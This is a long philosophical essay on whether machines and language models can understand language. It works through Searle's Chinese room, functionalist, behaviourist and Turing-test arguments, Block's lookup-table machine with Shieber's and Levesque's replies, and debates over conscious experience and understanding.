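Churchland and Churchland estimate that the magnet in the dark room moves too slowly by a factor of 10<sup>15</sup>. A man doing one sum a second is slower than a modern AI chip by roughly the same factor.

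A man who runs a model with 100 billion weights by hand has to do about 100 billion multiplications and roughly as many additions for each token. At one operation a second, a single token would take him about 6,300 years, which is longer than writing has existed. An answer of 100 tokens would take 630,000 years, and he would first have to do similar calculations for every token of the question.

Daniel Dennett called Searle's argument an "intuition pump", a story that leads people to a conclusion by steering what they imagine. He coined the term while discussing the argument with Douglas Hofstadter. Hauser (1997), in *Searle's Chinese Box*, quotes Hofstadter calling Searle's paper a "religious diatribe against AI". The calculation supports Dennett's complaint. People who picture a man with a rulebook probably imagine a few hundred pages and an afternoon's work. Nobody can picture 200 billion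 steps, so the feeling that nothing in the room could understand Chinese is weak evidence about a system that complex. Steven Pinker mentions a story about aliens who can't believe that humans think, because human heads are full of meat.

The number of steps makes no difference to Searle's claim about the man, and speed shouldn't matter to functionalists either, since the pattern of causes is the same at any speed. Eight billion people sharing the work perfectly would finish a token in 25 seconds, but it would be strange if adding more people made the system understand Chinese. So the scale of the calculation weakens Searle's appeal to how absurd the system seems, but it gives no reason to think that the system understands, because computing a weather forecast also takes billions of steps.

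### Which organisation would be enough?

Functionalists still need to explain why a stomach doesn't understand anything. Aaron Sloman (1985), in *What Enables a Machine to Understand?*, lists conditions typical of using symbols with understanding. He doesn't think any particular selection from the list defines real understanding. In his view, the ordinary word "understanding" covers a cluster of abilities, and people, animals and machines can have different abilities from that cluster.

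Several of his conditions concern the symbols. The system builds complex symbols out of simple ones by rules, and the meaning of a complex symbol depends on its parts and how they fit together. It connects some symbols with objects and others with properties, relations or actions. It can also compare and change symbols, add new ones and express conditions with something like "if".

Other conditions concern how the system uses its symbols. It can tell true statements from false ones by examining the things they are about, find and correct mistakes in what it has stored, and draw conclusions. It can also use the same symbol to ask a question, store a fact or set a goal. "The door is shut", for example, can be something to find out, remember or bring about. Sloman thinks communication is not essential, because creatures used internal symbols to perceive and plan before they used any to talk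 to each other.

Sloman argues that even simple computers meet some of these conditions. When a program contains the address of a location in the computer's memory, that symbol makes the machine read or change that location. In Sloman's view, the symbol therefore refers to the location for the machine itself, however people interpret it. He also thinks that a machine that counts its own operations uses number symbols much as a young child does, as a memorised sequence for counting things. This directly challenges Searle's claim that a computer's symbols have meaning only in the minds of its users. But it covers only things inside the machine and abstract things like numbers, not objects in the outside world such as hamburgers.

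Sloman relies on partial definitions to explain how a machine could understand words for things outside it. People blind from birth can learn much about colour words, because these are connected with words like "surface", "edge" and "pattern", which blind and sighted people share. He compares two machines, one with cameras and arms and the other with only a screen for exchanging text. He says the second can still think about the same world, as can a blind and paralysed person who is able to talk and listen. To refer to a particular thing such as the Tower of London, it needs some causal link with that thing, but the link can run through other speakers.

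Current machines are least likely to meet the condition about motives. Sloman points out that what people understand matters to them, and says that a machine would need its own desires and preferences for information to matter to it. Without them, it might understand well enough to be "an utterly slavish servant", but nobody should trust it to manage a company or look after children.

On this account, a stomach doesn't understand, since it doesn't build statements from parts or check whether they are true. A table of stored answers fails too, because it has no answer to a question nobody anticipated. Language models do much better. They combine words in new ways, draw inferences, discuss their own sentences and often find mistakes in what they have written. But Sloman also requires the right internal design, because the same behaviour can have different causes. We would therefore have to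 know how a model produces its answers as well as how good they are.

William Rapaport (1988), in *Syntactic semantics*, explains how understanding could be a special kind of syntax. Semantics is normally the study of how symbols relate to what they mean. But if a system also represents those meanings internally, the relation holds between two sets of internal symbols, and relations among symbols are syntax. For example, a machine might link the word "salt" to an internal symbol that it also links to symbols for white crystals, seawater and a certain taste. On Rapaport's view, understanding "salt" means having a rich enough network of such links.

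This seems to lead to a regress, because the machine would also have to understand the symbols for seawater and taste. Rapaport replies that a system usually understands one set of things in terms of another, but eventually reaches a set it understands in terms of itself. At that stage, understanding is just knowing how the symbols relate to each other.

Rapaport (2007), in *How Helen Keller used syntactic semantics to escape from a Chinese Room*, argues that a computer could come to understand language as Keller did. Keller, who was deaf and blind, grasped what words were for when her teacher spelled "water" into one of her hands while water ran over the other. On Rapaport's theory, she linked two things inside her, her representation of the spelled word and her representation of the water. That may be right, but water caused the second representation. A machine that had never had contact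 with water could have a symbol in the same place in its network of representations, and it is not obvious that this symbol would be about water.

### Does the right role fix what a word is about?

This problem affects functionalism generally, because a symbol could have the right role inside a system without being about anything in particular. Jerome Wakefield, for example, accepts that a scientific theory of meaning might overrule our intuitions about the Chinese room, but he thinks computational theories still leave the meaning of symbols too indeterminate. Searle makes a similar point with his example of reading the Chinese symbols as chess moves or stock market predictions.

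McCarthy answers that this is false for a text of any substantial length. Suppose somebody reads the Chinese character for "dog" as "IBM". She must then give the other characters in the sentence meanings that make it a sensible prediction about shares. The next time the character appears, it has to mean "IBM" again, and she has already fixed the meanings of some of its neighbours, so soon no reading works. According to McCarthy, an English message longer than about 20 letters in a simple substitution cipher generally has only one solution. Somebody could always invent a language in which a long Chinese conversation was a stock market prediction, but a description of that language would almost certainly be as long as the conversation. He thinks the same is true of the beliefs and goals we could ascribe to a machine that talked sensibly for long enough.

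That is a good answer to the chess example, but some alternative readings work however long the text is. Sloman gives one from logic. A circuit has two inputs and produces a 1 only when both of them are 1. If 1 means "true", the circuit computes "and". If 1 means "false", the same circuit computes "or":

| Inputs | Output | If 1 means "true" | If 1 means "false" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 1 | true and true is true | false or false is false |
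| 1, 0 | 0 | true and false is false | false or true is true |
| 0, 1 | 0 | false and true is false | true or false is true |
| 0, 0 | 0 | false and false is false | true or true is true |

If we make the same switch throughout the computer, every step of its logic is still correct, so nothing in the calculations shows which symbol means "true". Sloman thinks a system's goals can settle this, because true beliefs are generally the ones that help it achieve those goals. A machine that uses its records to look for salt will generally find it only if it treats the true records as true.

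A similar problem arises for some ordinary words. In an exact mirror image of our world, people would write the same books as we do, including the sentence "Most people write with their right hand", but by "right" they would mean the side that we call left. A machine that learned from those books would be identical to one that learned from ours. McCarthy's codebreaker could work out which word means "right" only because she already knows which hand most people write with.

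Sloman accepts that causal links with the world reduce such ambiguity but never remove it completely, and he thinks human concepts are also partly indeterminate. That seems reasonable for "mass" or "atom", whose meanings have changed as physicists learned more. It is harder to accept for "left", because someone who can't tell left from right doesn't fully understand the word. Functionalists can answer that a word's role includes the system's connections to the world, either through its own cameras and arms or through other speakers. But then two machines with the same internal organisation could mean opposite things by "left".

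## Is it enough to behave like someone who understands?

People ordinarily judge whether a speaker understands English by what she says and does, without inspecting her internal organisation. Some philosophers have held that understanding consists of nothing more than such behaviour. Textbooks tend to call them behaviourists, but the label covers several quite different views, so an objection to one may not affect the others.

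### Four views called behaviourism

*Logical behaviourism*, as textbooks describe it, is the claim that a statement about someone's mind means the same as a statement about how she behaves or would behave. Ayer's 1936 definition of mutual understanding comes close to this. But Crawford argues in *The Myth of Logical Behaviourism and the Origins of the Identity Theory* that the logical positivists whom textbooks cite for the view did not hold it. Carl Hempel's list of what would verify "Paul has a toothache" included Paul's blood pressure and events in his central nervous system, which nobody could work out just from knowing what "toothache" means. Rudolf Carnap took behaviour to be a sign of a state of the body. He wrote that anger is not the same as an angry organism's movements, just as being electrically charged is not the same as attracting other bodies.

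Gilbert Ryle's *The Concept of Mind* (1949) treats understanding as a kind of knowing how, without trying to translate psychology into physics. A parrot may squawk "Socrates is mortal" just after someone has stated premises from which this follows, but nobody calls the parrot logical. A boy who is thinking about cricket may give by rote the same answer to a multiplication problem as a boy who works it out. For Ryle, the second boy has a skill and need not be giving an extra, hidden performance in his head. People who act with skill are ready for surprises, tend not to repeat their mistakes and keep using a new trick that works. A boy knows how to play chess if he normally makes permitted moves, avoids forbidden ones and protests when his opponent makes them, even if he can't state the rules.

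According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Gilbert Ryle*, Ryle thought that learning what an expression means is learning to use it correctly, which is more like learning a drill than coming across a new object. He was not, according to the entry, a behaviourist in the usual sense. He uses mental words freely in his explanations, so Chisholm's complaint that such words keep reappearing in behavioural theories has little force against him.

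Ludwig Wittgenstein, in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), advises against thinking of understanding as a mental process. In his example, a pupil sees the numbers 1, 5, 11, 19, 29 and says that he can go on. Perhaps a formula occurred to him, or perhaps he only felt that it was easy. Neither event is the understanding, because a formula could occur to someone who didn't know how to use it. We accept the pupil's claim because of the circumstances, such as what he has learned before and whether he goes on correctly.

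Wittgenstein also imagines people trained to serve as reading machines. He counts turning print into speech as reading, whether or not the reader understands it. A beginner sometimes makes the right sound by luck. Later he usually gets the words right, and the teacher says that he can read. Wittgenstein asks which was the first word he really read, and answers that the question makes no sense here. It could make sense for an actual machine, since an engineer might say that it began to read once she had connected certain wires. A language model is an awkward case because it is a machine but acquires its skill gradually, as the beginner does. Nobody could name the first sentence it understood, but that doesn't show that it understands none.

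Turing (1950) thought the question "Can machines think?" was too meaningless to discuss, and proposed to replace it with a game in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. He gave no account of understanding, but he treated success in the game as enough to credit a machine with thought. He did not treat success as necessary, since a machine might think and still be bad at imitating people.

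### Learned "parrot fashion"

Turing was partly answering the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson, who had said that no machine would equal a brain until it could write a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it felt, and know that it had written the sonnet. Turing replied that, on the most extreme version of this view, the only way to be sure that a machine thinks is to be the machine. By the same reasoning, nobody could be sure that anyone else thinks. Instead of arguing about this forever, he wrote, people usually adopt "the polite convention that everyone thinks".

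Turing also points out that examiners already use a version of his game, the viva voce or oral examination, to find out whether a student really understands something or has learned it "parrot fashion". He imagines a machine that has written a sonnet comparing someone to a summer's day. The examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well, and the machine says that it wouldn't scan. The examiner suggests "a winter's day", which would scan, but the machine objects that nobody wants to be compared to one. The examiner gets it to agree that Mr. Pickwick reminds it of Christmas, then remarks that Christmas is a winter's day. The machine answers that "a winter's day" means a typical one, not a special one like Christmas.

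This is a good test because each question depends on the last answer. A student who had memorised an essay about the sonnet might answer the first question but would probably fail by the third. But all the questions are about words and what people associate with them, so a witness who had never felt cold could answer them. The dialogue is also so well known that it is probably in a language model's training data, so an examiner today would have to make up her own questions.

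Turing knew that a machine can give good answers without revealing how it produces them. He had written a small program for the Manchester computer that answered any sixteen-figure number with another, and he defied anyone to learn enough from its answers to predict the next one. He had made a similar point the year before, according to *The Mind and the Computing Machine*, the notes of a discussion in Manchester. Michael Polanyi argued that a machine is fully specifiable but a mind is not. Turing replied that people call the mind unspecifiable only because nobody has specified it yet. He said that it would be impossible to discover the program in even quite a simple machine, and that we are in the same position with the brain.

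### The other minds reply

Turing's polite convention reappears in an objection to the Chinese room that Searle calls the other minds reply. According to this reply, we know only from other people's behaviour that they understand Chinese, so if a computer passes the same tests, we should credit it with understanding too.

Searle answers that his argument is about what he attributes to other people when he says they understand, not how he knows that they do. He argues that he must be attributing more than running a program and producing the right output, because both could happen without understanding. He adds that it is no answer to "feign anesthesia", an old joke that Ayer also repeated against behaviourism.

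Searle is right to distinguish evidence of understanding from understanding itself. A high thermometer reading is good evidence of a fever, but it isn't the fever. But he relies on his earlier conclusion that nothing in the Chinese room understands Chinese, a conclusion that defenders of the systems reply deny. He also doesn't say how good the evidence from behaviour is.

Other people have brains like ours and learned their languages much as we did, which gives us a reason beyond their behaviour to be more confident that they understand than that a machine giving the same answers does. But a familiar kind of brain can't be essential to understanding. Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), imagines that we meet Martians, learn their languages, enjoy their films and publish in their journals. Psychologists then discover that Martian minds work very differently from ours. Block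 thinks it would be crude chauvinism to conclude that the Martians were never intelligent.

### A machine that looks up every reply

Although Block accepts that very different mechanisms could produce intelligence, he argues that some could not, however well the machine behaves. He uses "intelligence" to mean having thought or reason, but his argument also applies to understanding language.

Block first makes the behaviourist's position as strong as he can. If intelligence were defined as passing Turing's test, whether a machine was intelligent would depend on how gullible the judges were. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum wrote a program that imitated a psychiatrist by looking for key words. If someone typed "My father is afraid of everybody", it might ask what else came to mind when they thought of their father. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it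 in private. Block removes the judges from the definition and considers the view that intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever anyone might say. He says "capacity" so that the definition covers people who are paralysed or who choose to play dumb. The definition also seems to exclude impostors, since it's hard to see how an unintelligent being could pretend perfectly to be intelligent.

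He then describes a machine that could. A large team of programmers lists every possible hour-long typed conversation in which at least one side's remarks make sense. To keep the replies consistent, they might write whatever Block's Aunt Bertha would have said. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds all the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. When the judge replies, the machine does the same with the conversations that begin with those three sentences, and so on.

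The machine has a sensible reply to anything, but Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, a programmer thought of the pun beforehand. Block compares it to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. His moves are brilliant, but they are not evidence that he is good at chess.

Block denies that the same is true of every machine merely because people design them. He thinks that if engineers gave a machine general ways of learning and solving problems, its intelligence would be its own, just as a child's is her own even if her parents worked hard to produce it. So, unlike Searle, he isn't arguing that no program could be enough for understanding. His argument also doesn't apply directly to language models, because no programmer wrote their replies.

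The table is a problem for Ryle. He can tell the boy who calculates from the boy who answers by rote because the second boy will sooner or later meet a problem whose answer he hasn't learned. Block's machine answers everything by rote, but it never runs out of answers during the hour. To explain what is wrong with it, we seem to have to mention how it produces its answers. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, argues that what matters is the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner processes. But the machine's replies are ones an intelligent person might give. A behaviourist could point out that the programmers chose the replies before anybody spoke to the machine, but that is also a fact about how the replies were produced.

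### A table too big for the universe

Suppose the judge has a vocabulary of 10,000 words and types 100 words during the conversation. Each word has 10,000 possibilities, so there are 10,000<sup>100</sup>, or 10<sup>400</sup>, possible sequences. The observable universe contains about 10<sup>80</sup> atoms. Even if each atom could store a whole reply, the table would need the atoms of about 10<sup>320</sup> universes.

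Most of these sequences are gibberish, but the table must still cover them, because a judge may type gibberish and a person would respond to it. Even without gibberish, the table soon becomes too large. Block considers an estimate that English has about 10<sup>30</sup> grammatical sentences of 20 words, and supposes, as a pure guess, that 10<sup>15</sup> of them make sense. There would then be 10<sup>1500</sup> possible hour-long conversations of 100 sentences. On the same figures, there would be 10<sup>75</sup> conversations of five sentences and 10<sup>90</sup> of six, so by the sixth sentence the table would need more entries than there are atoms.

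Block replies that his argument needs only a logically possible machine. The behaviourist offers a definition, and a definition must hold in imaginary cases too. If something could have the capacity without being intelligent, intelligence is not that capacity.

The computer scientist Stuart Shieber accepts this point about definitions, but in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (2007) he asks whether a conversation could still show that a real machine isn't using such a table. He first has to infer a general capacity from a limited number of questions. If you throw darts at random at a board you can't see, and most of them land on red, then most of the board is probably red. Suppose a machine has the general capacity if it would respond sensibly to more than half of all possible series of remarks. If a judge picks *k* series at random, the probability that a machine without the capacity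 would respond sensibly to more than three quarters of them is less than e<sup>−k/16</sup>, where e is about 2.718. For 100 series this is about 1 in 500, and for 1,000 it is about 1 in 10<sup>27</sup>.

Shieber then works out how long a table could keep this up. He assumes that the smallest volume physics allows us to distinguish can store at most one bit, a single 0 or 1. On that assumption, the accessible universe has room for fewer than 10<sup>200</sup> bits. A string of *n* bits can take 2<sup>n</sup> forms, and 2<sup>n</sup> reaches 10<sup>200</sup> when *n* is about 665. English carries roughly five bits per word, so the possible conversations outnumber the available bits after about 140 words, or less than a minute of speech. Even if the universe had room for 10<sup>1200</sup> bits, the table would fail after about 800 words.

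In a later paper, *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines* (2014), Shieber takes into account that a bigger store is slower, because no signal can travel faster than light. This reduces the limit to about 27 seconds. A store with a radius of one mile, holding a trillion bits per cubic centimetre, would last less than six seconds.

So a machine that talks sensibly for an hour with a judge who can ask anything isn't using Block's table, but it might be using a smaller one. Shieber's calculation assumes that the judge picks her remarks at random from all possible remarks, whereas real judges ask about the weather, jobs and families. Block suggests that programmers could store replies to a limited number of conversations and get through the rest with tricks like Weizenbaum's. The judge therefore has to ask questions that nobody could have anticipated. Shieber adds that someone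 who only reads the transcript has much weaker evidence than the judge, because the reader can't rule out that the judge and the machine's makers arranged the questions in advance. He also says he has answered only Block's objection, and has not shown that passing the test is sufficient for intelligence.

### The summation room

Even if no table could produce the right answers, some other method might do so without understanding. Levesque, in *Is it Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?* (2009), looks for one in a task that is easier to analyse than Chinese. A man who doesn't know how to add sits in a room. People pass him lists of twenty ten-digit numbers, and he uses a book to find the sums.

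Book A, one possible book, has ten billion chapters, each with ten billion sections, and so on down to twenty levels. The man turns to the chapter for the first number, then the section for the second, and continues down the levels until he reaches the answer. He isn't adding, but the book would need 10<sup>200</sup> entries. Even on Levesque's generous figure of 10<sup>100</sup> atoms in the universe, each atom would have to hold 10<sup>100</sup> numbers. It might be possible to build a book with only 10<sup>20</sup> of the entries, but it would almost certainly not contain a list chosen at random.

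Book B is only a pamphlet, with a table giving the sum of any two single digits and instructions for working through the columns from right to left. To find 27 + 15, for example, the man looks up 7 and 5, gets 12, writes down 2 and carries 1. He then combines 2, 1 and the carried 1 to get 4, which makes 42. Levesque says that anyone who memorises this pamphlet has learned to add, even if they have never heard of addition and don't know that the marks stand for numbers.

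Book B also contains a table, so using one doesn't rule out adding. Another of Levesque's books relies on a device that stores the sums of all 10<sup>20</sup> pairs of ten-digit numbers. The man uses it repeatedly to work through the list, keeping track of what he has to carry. Levesque counts this as addition too, because the man is in effect using ten billion different digits instead of ten and could easily extend the method to longer lists. But if the man only had to add two ten-digit numbers and looked up the answer in one step, Levesque would not say that he knew how to add.

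Levesque concludes that when there are too many answers to look up, the only alternative is to take the numbers apart, work on the pieces and put the results together. If a procedure does this for any list, without outside help, we would call it addition, however odd it looked. This is more a judgement about how we use the word than a proof about every possible book, but it is convincing. In 1962, mathematicians discovered a much faster way to multiply, and it is still multiplication although it looks nothing like the method taught at school.

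The same reasoning applies to a language model. A model with 100 billion weights can't store a separate answer for each of the roughly 10<sup>20</sup> pairs of ten-digit numbers. So if it reliably adds randomly chosen pairs without a calculator, it must be using some general method.

Returning to Searle, Levesque sees no reason to think that an unrestricted conversation in Chinese, which is far more complicated than a sum, would be easier to fake. If there is no way to fake addition, he argues, a man who memorised a rulebook good enough for Chinese would know Chinese.

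This step is less convincing. A sum has one right answer, but many replies are acceptable in a conversation, including vague ones, so a poor method may go unnoticed for a long time. And if the man with the pamphlet can add without knowing that his marks stand for numbers, the man with the rulebook might have a real method for conversing in Chinese without knowing what any character stands for. He would then understand Chinese only if understanding it were no more than being able to converse in it.

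### Strong evidence, but not a definition

Block is right that understanding doesn't consist in giving sensible replies, and this holds even though his table is too big to exist. But a machine that can't exist does little to weaken the evidence of understanding we get from a real conversation. In the same way, footprints in the snow are excellent evidence that someone has walked past, although it's logically possible that the wind made them.

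The strength of the evidence depends on what else could have produced the replies. If a machine gives good answers to a long series of connected questions that nobody could have prepared for, we can rule out pure memorisation and be fairly confident that it has some general method. We learn much less from the conversation about which method it uses. Block imagines a computer that calculates the path of every particle in your body to work out what your fingers would type. It needs no gigantic table, and it could keep going for years. Block thinks it would only be computing the paths of particles, and would not itself be intelligent. He was also doubtful about a robot that reproduced your behaviour by calculating from a theory of your psychology, but he later told Shieber that those remarks went too far.

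It is hard to say whether such a simulation would understand anything, and talking to it more would not help, because it would reply exactly as you would. Most real cases are easier. Someone who wants to know whether a machine understands "borrow" can check whether it notices when other people misuse the word, corrects its own mistakes and copes with new situations. Ryle described these signs of skill, and they are good evidence of understanding even if they don't define it.

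### Do language models take part in language games?

Some of Wittgenstein's followers object that judging a model by its replies leaves out the part other people play in giving words meaning. Wittgenstein used the term *language game* for an activity in which words have a use. In his best-known example, a builder calls out "Slab!" and his assistant brings him one. On this view, words get their meaning from what people do with them together, so a machine might produce all the right words without taking part in the activity.

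Fenoglio's *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) describes several recent attempts to apply this idea to language models. O'Connor concludes that behaviour alone can't settle whether models are fellow participants in language games. Mallory thinks Wittgenstein helps explain how models can produce coherent language without human-like understanding. Mollema accepts that models are language users in a functional sense, but argues that Wittgenstein's approach doesn't support describing them in psychological terms.

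Fenoglio says that people and language models are playing a new kind of language game, in which only the people are responsible. They decide whether what the model writes is correct, they are accountable for it, and it has practical force only if they accept it. He relies on the American philosopher Robert Brandom, who holds that to assert something is to make a commitment that others can challenge. If a friend tells you that a museum is open and it is closed, you can complain to her, and she may apologise or lose your trust. If a language model produces the same false statement, Fenoglio would direct the complaint to the company that runs the model or to the person who relied on it.

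Fenoglio thinks this would be true however capable the models became, because they lack a position among people who hold each other to account, and no behaviour could show that they had one. He leaves open whether future institutions could give them such a position.

This is a plausible account of who is responsible for what a model writes, but it is much less informative about whether the model understands it, which Fenoglio regards as a secondary question. A prisoner whose word nobody accepts, and to whom nobody owes an explanation, may still understand everything the guards say. The boy in Ryle's chess example also protests when his opponent breaks the rules, and a model does something similar when it points out that a user has confused "imply" with "infer". Fenoglio could reply that the model's correction doesn't count until a person accepts it, whereas other players can hold the boy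 to the rules in turn. That is a good reason to call the boy a participant, but Ryle thought a boy could learn the rules partly by watching others play, so he might know a good deal about chess before anyone let him join a game.

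## Does understanding words require conscious experience?

The boy who watches chess and the prisoner who listens to the guards are conscious, but nobody knows whether a language model is. Some philosophers think consciousness matters more to understanding than what a system can say or how it works inside. On the strongest version of their view, a being without experiences can't understand anything, even if it answers every question as well as a person would.

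### The news in French

The best-known example comes from the philosopher Galen Strawson's *Mental Reality* (1994), in which two men listen to the same news broadcast in French. Jacques speaks only French and Jack speaks only English. In one sense they hear the same thing, but their experiences are very different, because Jacques has what Strawson calls an "understanding-experience" and Jack doesn't.

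Strawson, in *Real Intentionality v.2* (2005), compares hearing "I'm reading War and Peace" with hearing "barath abalori trafalon". He says the listener hears sounds both times but also has an experience of understanding the first time. If there were no such experience, he argues, a person who had just spent two minutes reading an article would have had nothing but sensations during that time, which he thinks is obviously false.

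Chudnoff, in *Phenomenal Contrast Arguments for Cognitive Phenomenology* (2015), quotes the passage about Jacques and Jack and sets out the argument in steps, roughly as follows:

1. Jacques and Jack have different experiences.
2. Their sensory states are the same.
3. Their cognitive states are different, since only Jacques understands.
4. Only a sensory difference or a cognitive difference could explain why their experiences differ.
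5. So the cognitive difference explains it.

Chudnoff doubts the second step. Jacques may hear the sound as divided into words and sentences, and he may picture what the newsreader describes. If the news is about a factory collapse, he may also feel sad or angry while Jack feels nothing. Strawson can accept all this, because he needs only the weaker claim that such differences don't explain the whole contrast. But Chudnoff sees no good way to settle whether they do. He believes a more elaborate argument can show that some thinking has a feel that no sensations could produce.

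The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cognitive Phenomenology* gives another example, which avoids some of these problems. A person hears "I am going to the bank" and takes it to be about money in one case and a river in another. The language is familiar and the sounds are identical, so the way she groups the sounds can't explain any difference in her experience. She need not picture a building or a river either. A sceptic can still deny that the two experiences differ, as O'Callaghan denied that the three uses of "pole" and "poll" sound different. Philosophers who examine their own experience carefully give conflicting reports, and the encyclopedia mentions that people may differ in this respect.

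Even if Strawson is right about Jacques, his example shows only that understanding French changes what it is like to listen to French. It doesn't show that Jacques would stop understanding the news if that experience disappeared. Nes (2016), in *On What We Experience When We Hear People Speak*, describes two people who hear the same Italian speech with an English translation. Both learn what the speaker is saying, but only one needs the translation. Nes thinks that listening to the Italian can still be different for them, because the fluent listener grasps the meaning immediately. But they also differ in ability, since only the fluent listener could follow the speech without the translation. The case therefore gives us no reason to prefer the experience to the ability as an account of the fluent listener's understanding.

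People also seem to understand a good deal without any experience that stands out. A driver absorbed in conversation may follow her navigation system's instruction to turn left and not remember it a minute later. Strawson himself accepts that our ability to interpret speech seems to rest on processes we never experience, and he points out that people in conversation usually reply sensibly without consciously working out what to say first.

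### Could a state have content if it could never be conscious?

Searle's *connection principle*, published in 1990, holds that a state has intrinsic intentionality (the kind that doesn't depend on anyone's interpretation) only if it is conscious or could in principle become conscious. His argument doesn't rely on how understanding feels.

Searle's argument starts from the fact that people always think of a thing in some particular way, which he calls the "aspectual shape" of the thought. A cook may believe that the jar contains salt without believing that it contains sodium chloride, though they are the same substance. In dreamless sleep she still has the belief, but the only activity in her head is that of cells. Searle thinks that no description of this activity could show that the belief is about salt as salt, and not as sodium chloride. He concludes that the sleeping cook has the belief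 only because her brain is in a state that can produce the conscious thought.

Searle's view allows for ordinary unconscious beliefs, but it rules out mental states that nobody could ever become aware of. These include the rules that, according to many linguists, people unconsciously use to work out the grammar of a sentence. For Searle, these are only events in the brain. If he is right, a machine that could never be conscious would have no thoughts about salt or beliefs about what "salt" means.

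Fodor and Lepore, in *What Is The Connection Principle?*, complain that Searle's only argument is that he can't think of anything besides a connection to consciousness that would distinguish original intentionality from an imitation. Block, in *Consciousness and accessibility*, doubts that many cognitive scientists care whether states inaccessible to consciousness count as mental. A theory of grammar could explain how people process sentences whether or not we called the states it described mental.

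A functionalist can also suggest that the cook's belief might get its aspect from the actions and inferences it would lead her to. If a recipe calls for salt, she will reach for the jar, but if a chemist asks for sodium chloride, she will say she has none. Her brain is organised so that she would do these things, and it stays that way while she sleeps. Searle would say that such tendencies are only evidence of what she believes. But he would have to explain why being able to produce a conscious thought makes a sleeping brain's state a belief about salt, while being able to produce all the right actions and inferences does not.

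Strawson has a more detailed argument that consciousness is needed. Suppose Lucy is thinking about a moose called Mandy, whom she once saw. The moose caused her thought, but so did the light that reached her eyes and the activity in her optic nerves. Strawson asks why her thought is about Mandy rather than one of these other causes. He answers that Lucy's experience includes taking her thought to be about a particular animal, and that this determines which cause the thought is about.

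Strawson contrasts her with a robot that has no experiences and goes round a room collecting purple pyramids. The state that leads the robot to pick up a pyramid is caused partly by the pyramid, but also by the light and the signals from its sensors. He sees no fact that makes the state about the pyramid and not equally about the signals. He adds that a robot without experience can't be wrong about the pyramid, because it doesn't take its states to be about anything.

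This is a problem for anyone who thinks that a state is simply about whatever causes it. But the robot's states may be linked more closely to the pyramid than to any one signal. As the robot moves around the pyramid, the light reaching its sensors changes, while the same internal state keeps guiding its arm to the same object. Strawson replies that engineers could have trained the robot in a simulator with no real pyramids, and that its states wouldn't become about pyramids just because the engineers moved it into a real room. However, he says something similar about people. In his example, a freak event in Louis's brain gives him the same experience as Lucy. Louis thinks he has a real moose in mind, but his experience isn't about Mandy, the moose Lucy has in mind. So having an experience isn't enough to make a thought about a particular thing, because the causes of the experience matter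 too.

Strawson also says that the quality of an experience, considered by itself, can't be true or false. That leaves open how Lucy's experience singles out the animal. Saying that she takes it to be about an animal accurately describes what she does, but "takes it to be about" is already an intentional expression. Chisholm found that such expressions kept reappearing in behavioural theories of signs, and the same thing happens here in a theory based on experience.

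### Words that nobody noticed seeing

If people could grasp the meaning of a word without being aware of seeing it, understanding would not always be an experience. Psychologists have tested this by showing people words too briefly for them to notice.

In *Imaging unconscious semantic priming* (1998), Stanislas Dehaene, Lionel Naccache and colleagues showed people a number and asked them to press one key if it was larger than 5 and another if it was smaller. Just before it, another number appeared for 43 milliseconds between two strings of random letters, which kept people from seeing it. Either number could be a digit or a word. People answered about 24 milliseconds faster when the hidden number was on the same side of 5 as the visible one. But when asked directly, they could not reliably tell whether a hidden number had appeared.

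People seem to have unconsciously registered that nine, for instance, is more than 5, though the hidden word might only have triggered a practised key press, because they had already responded to the same numbers many times as visible targets. An experiment by Richard Abrams and Anthony Greenwald, published in 2000, shows how such results can mislead. Participants practised classifying words as pleasant or unpleasant, including the unpleasant words "smut" and "bile". Afterwards a hidden "smile", which contains pieces of both, affected their responses as if it were an unpleasant word. They were reacting to fragments of practised words, and the meaning of "smile" had no detectable effect. Naccache and Dehaene then reported in 2001 that hidden numbers influenced people even when those numbers had never appeared as visible targets, which is better evidence that meaning was involved, at least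 for a small set of familiar numbers.

Understanding a sentence takes more than this, because one has to combine the words. Asael Sklar and colleagues claimed in *Reading and doing arithmetic nonconsciously* (2012) that people can do that unconsciously too. They showed a phrase to one eye and rapidly changing patterns to the other, which can keep the phrase out of awareness for a second or more. People saw strange phrases such as "I ironed coffee" sooner than ordinary ones, as if they had worked out that the phrases were strange before seeing them.

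Hugh Rabagliati, Alexander Robertson and David Carmel tried to confirm that people can understand language without being aware of it in *The importance of awareness for understanding language* (2018). In ten studies designed to detect even small effects, they found no evidence that people understood a phrase, or even a single word, before becoming aware of it. The length of the text and the familiarity of its alphabet did make a difference. Their simulations also showed that a common way of excluding unusual response times from this kind of data can easily produce false positives.

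These studies used a different method from the experiments with numbers, so their failure doesn't refute the earlier results. But the evidence that people can unconsciously understand a familiar word is much better than the evidence that they can unconsciously understand a new sentence. Perhaps people do have to be aware of a sentence to combine the meanings of its words. That would be a fact about human brains, and wouldn't show that anything else must be conscious to do the same. The participants were also all conscious people, so even a perfect demonstration of unconscious reading wouldn't show that a being with no consciousness could understand anything.

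### What this means for a machine

Suppose a language model answers questions well, but we don't know whether it has any experiences. Whether we should say it understands words depends on how understanding is related to consciousness.

If understanding is a kind of experience, the model understands a sentence only if it has that experience when it processes the sentence, and its answers can't show whether it does. One problem for this view is that people can feel that they understand something and be wrong. Another is that we naturally say a French speaker understands French even while fast asleep. A defender can reply that the view is about understanding particular utterances, not knowing a language, but that doesn't explain how the feeling of understanding can be mistaken.

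In *Mental Reality*, Strawson takes the more cautious view that only a conscious being can understand, although its understanding need not be an experience. He defines a mental being as one that has experiences or is currently capable of having them, and says that only such a being can have mental properties. On this view, a sleeping man can believe that water is wet without experiencing anything, but a machine that never has experiences can't believe or understand anything. Strawson says he is setting out an intuition, not arguing for it.

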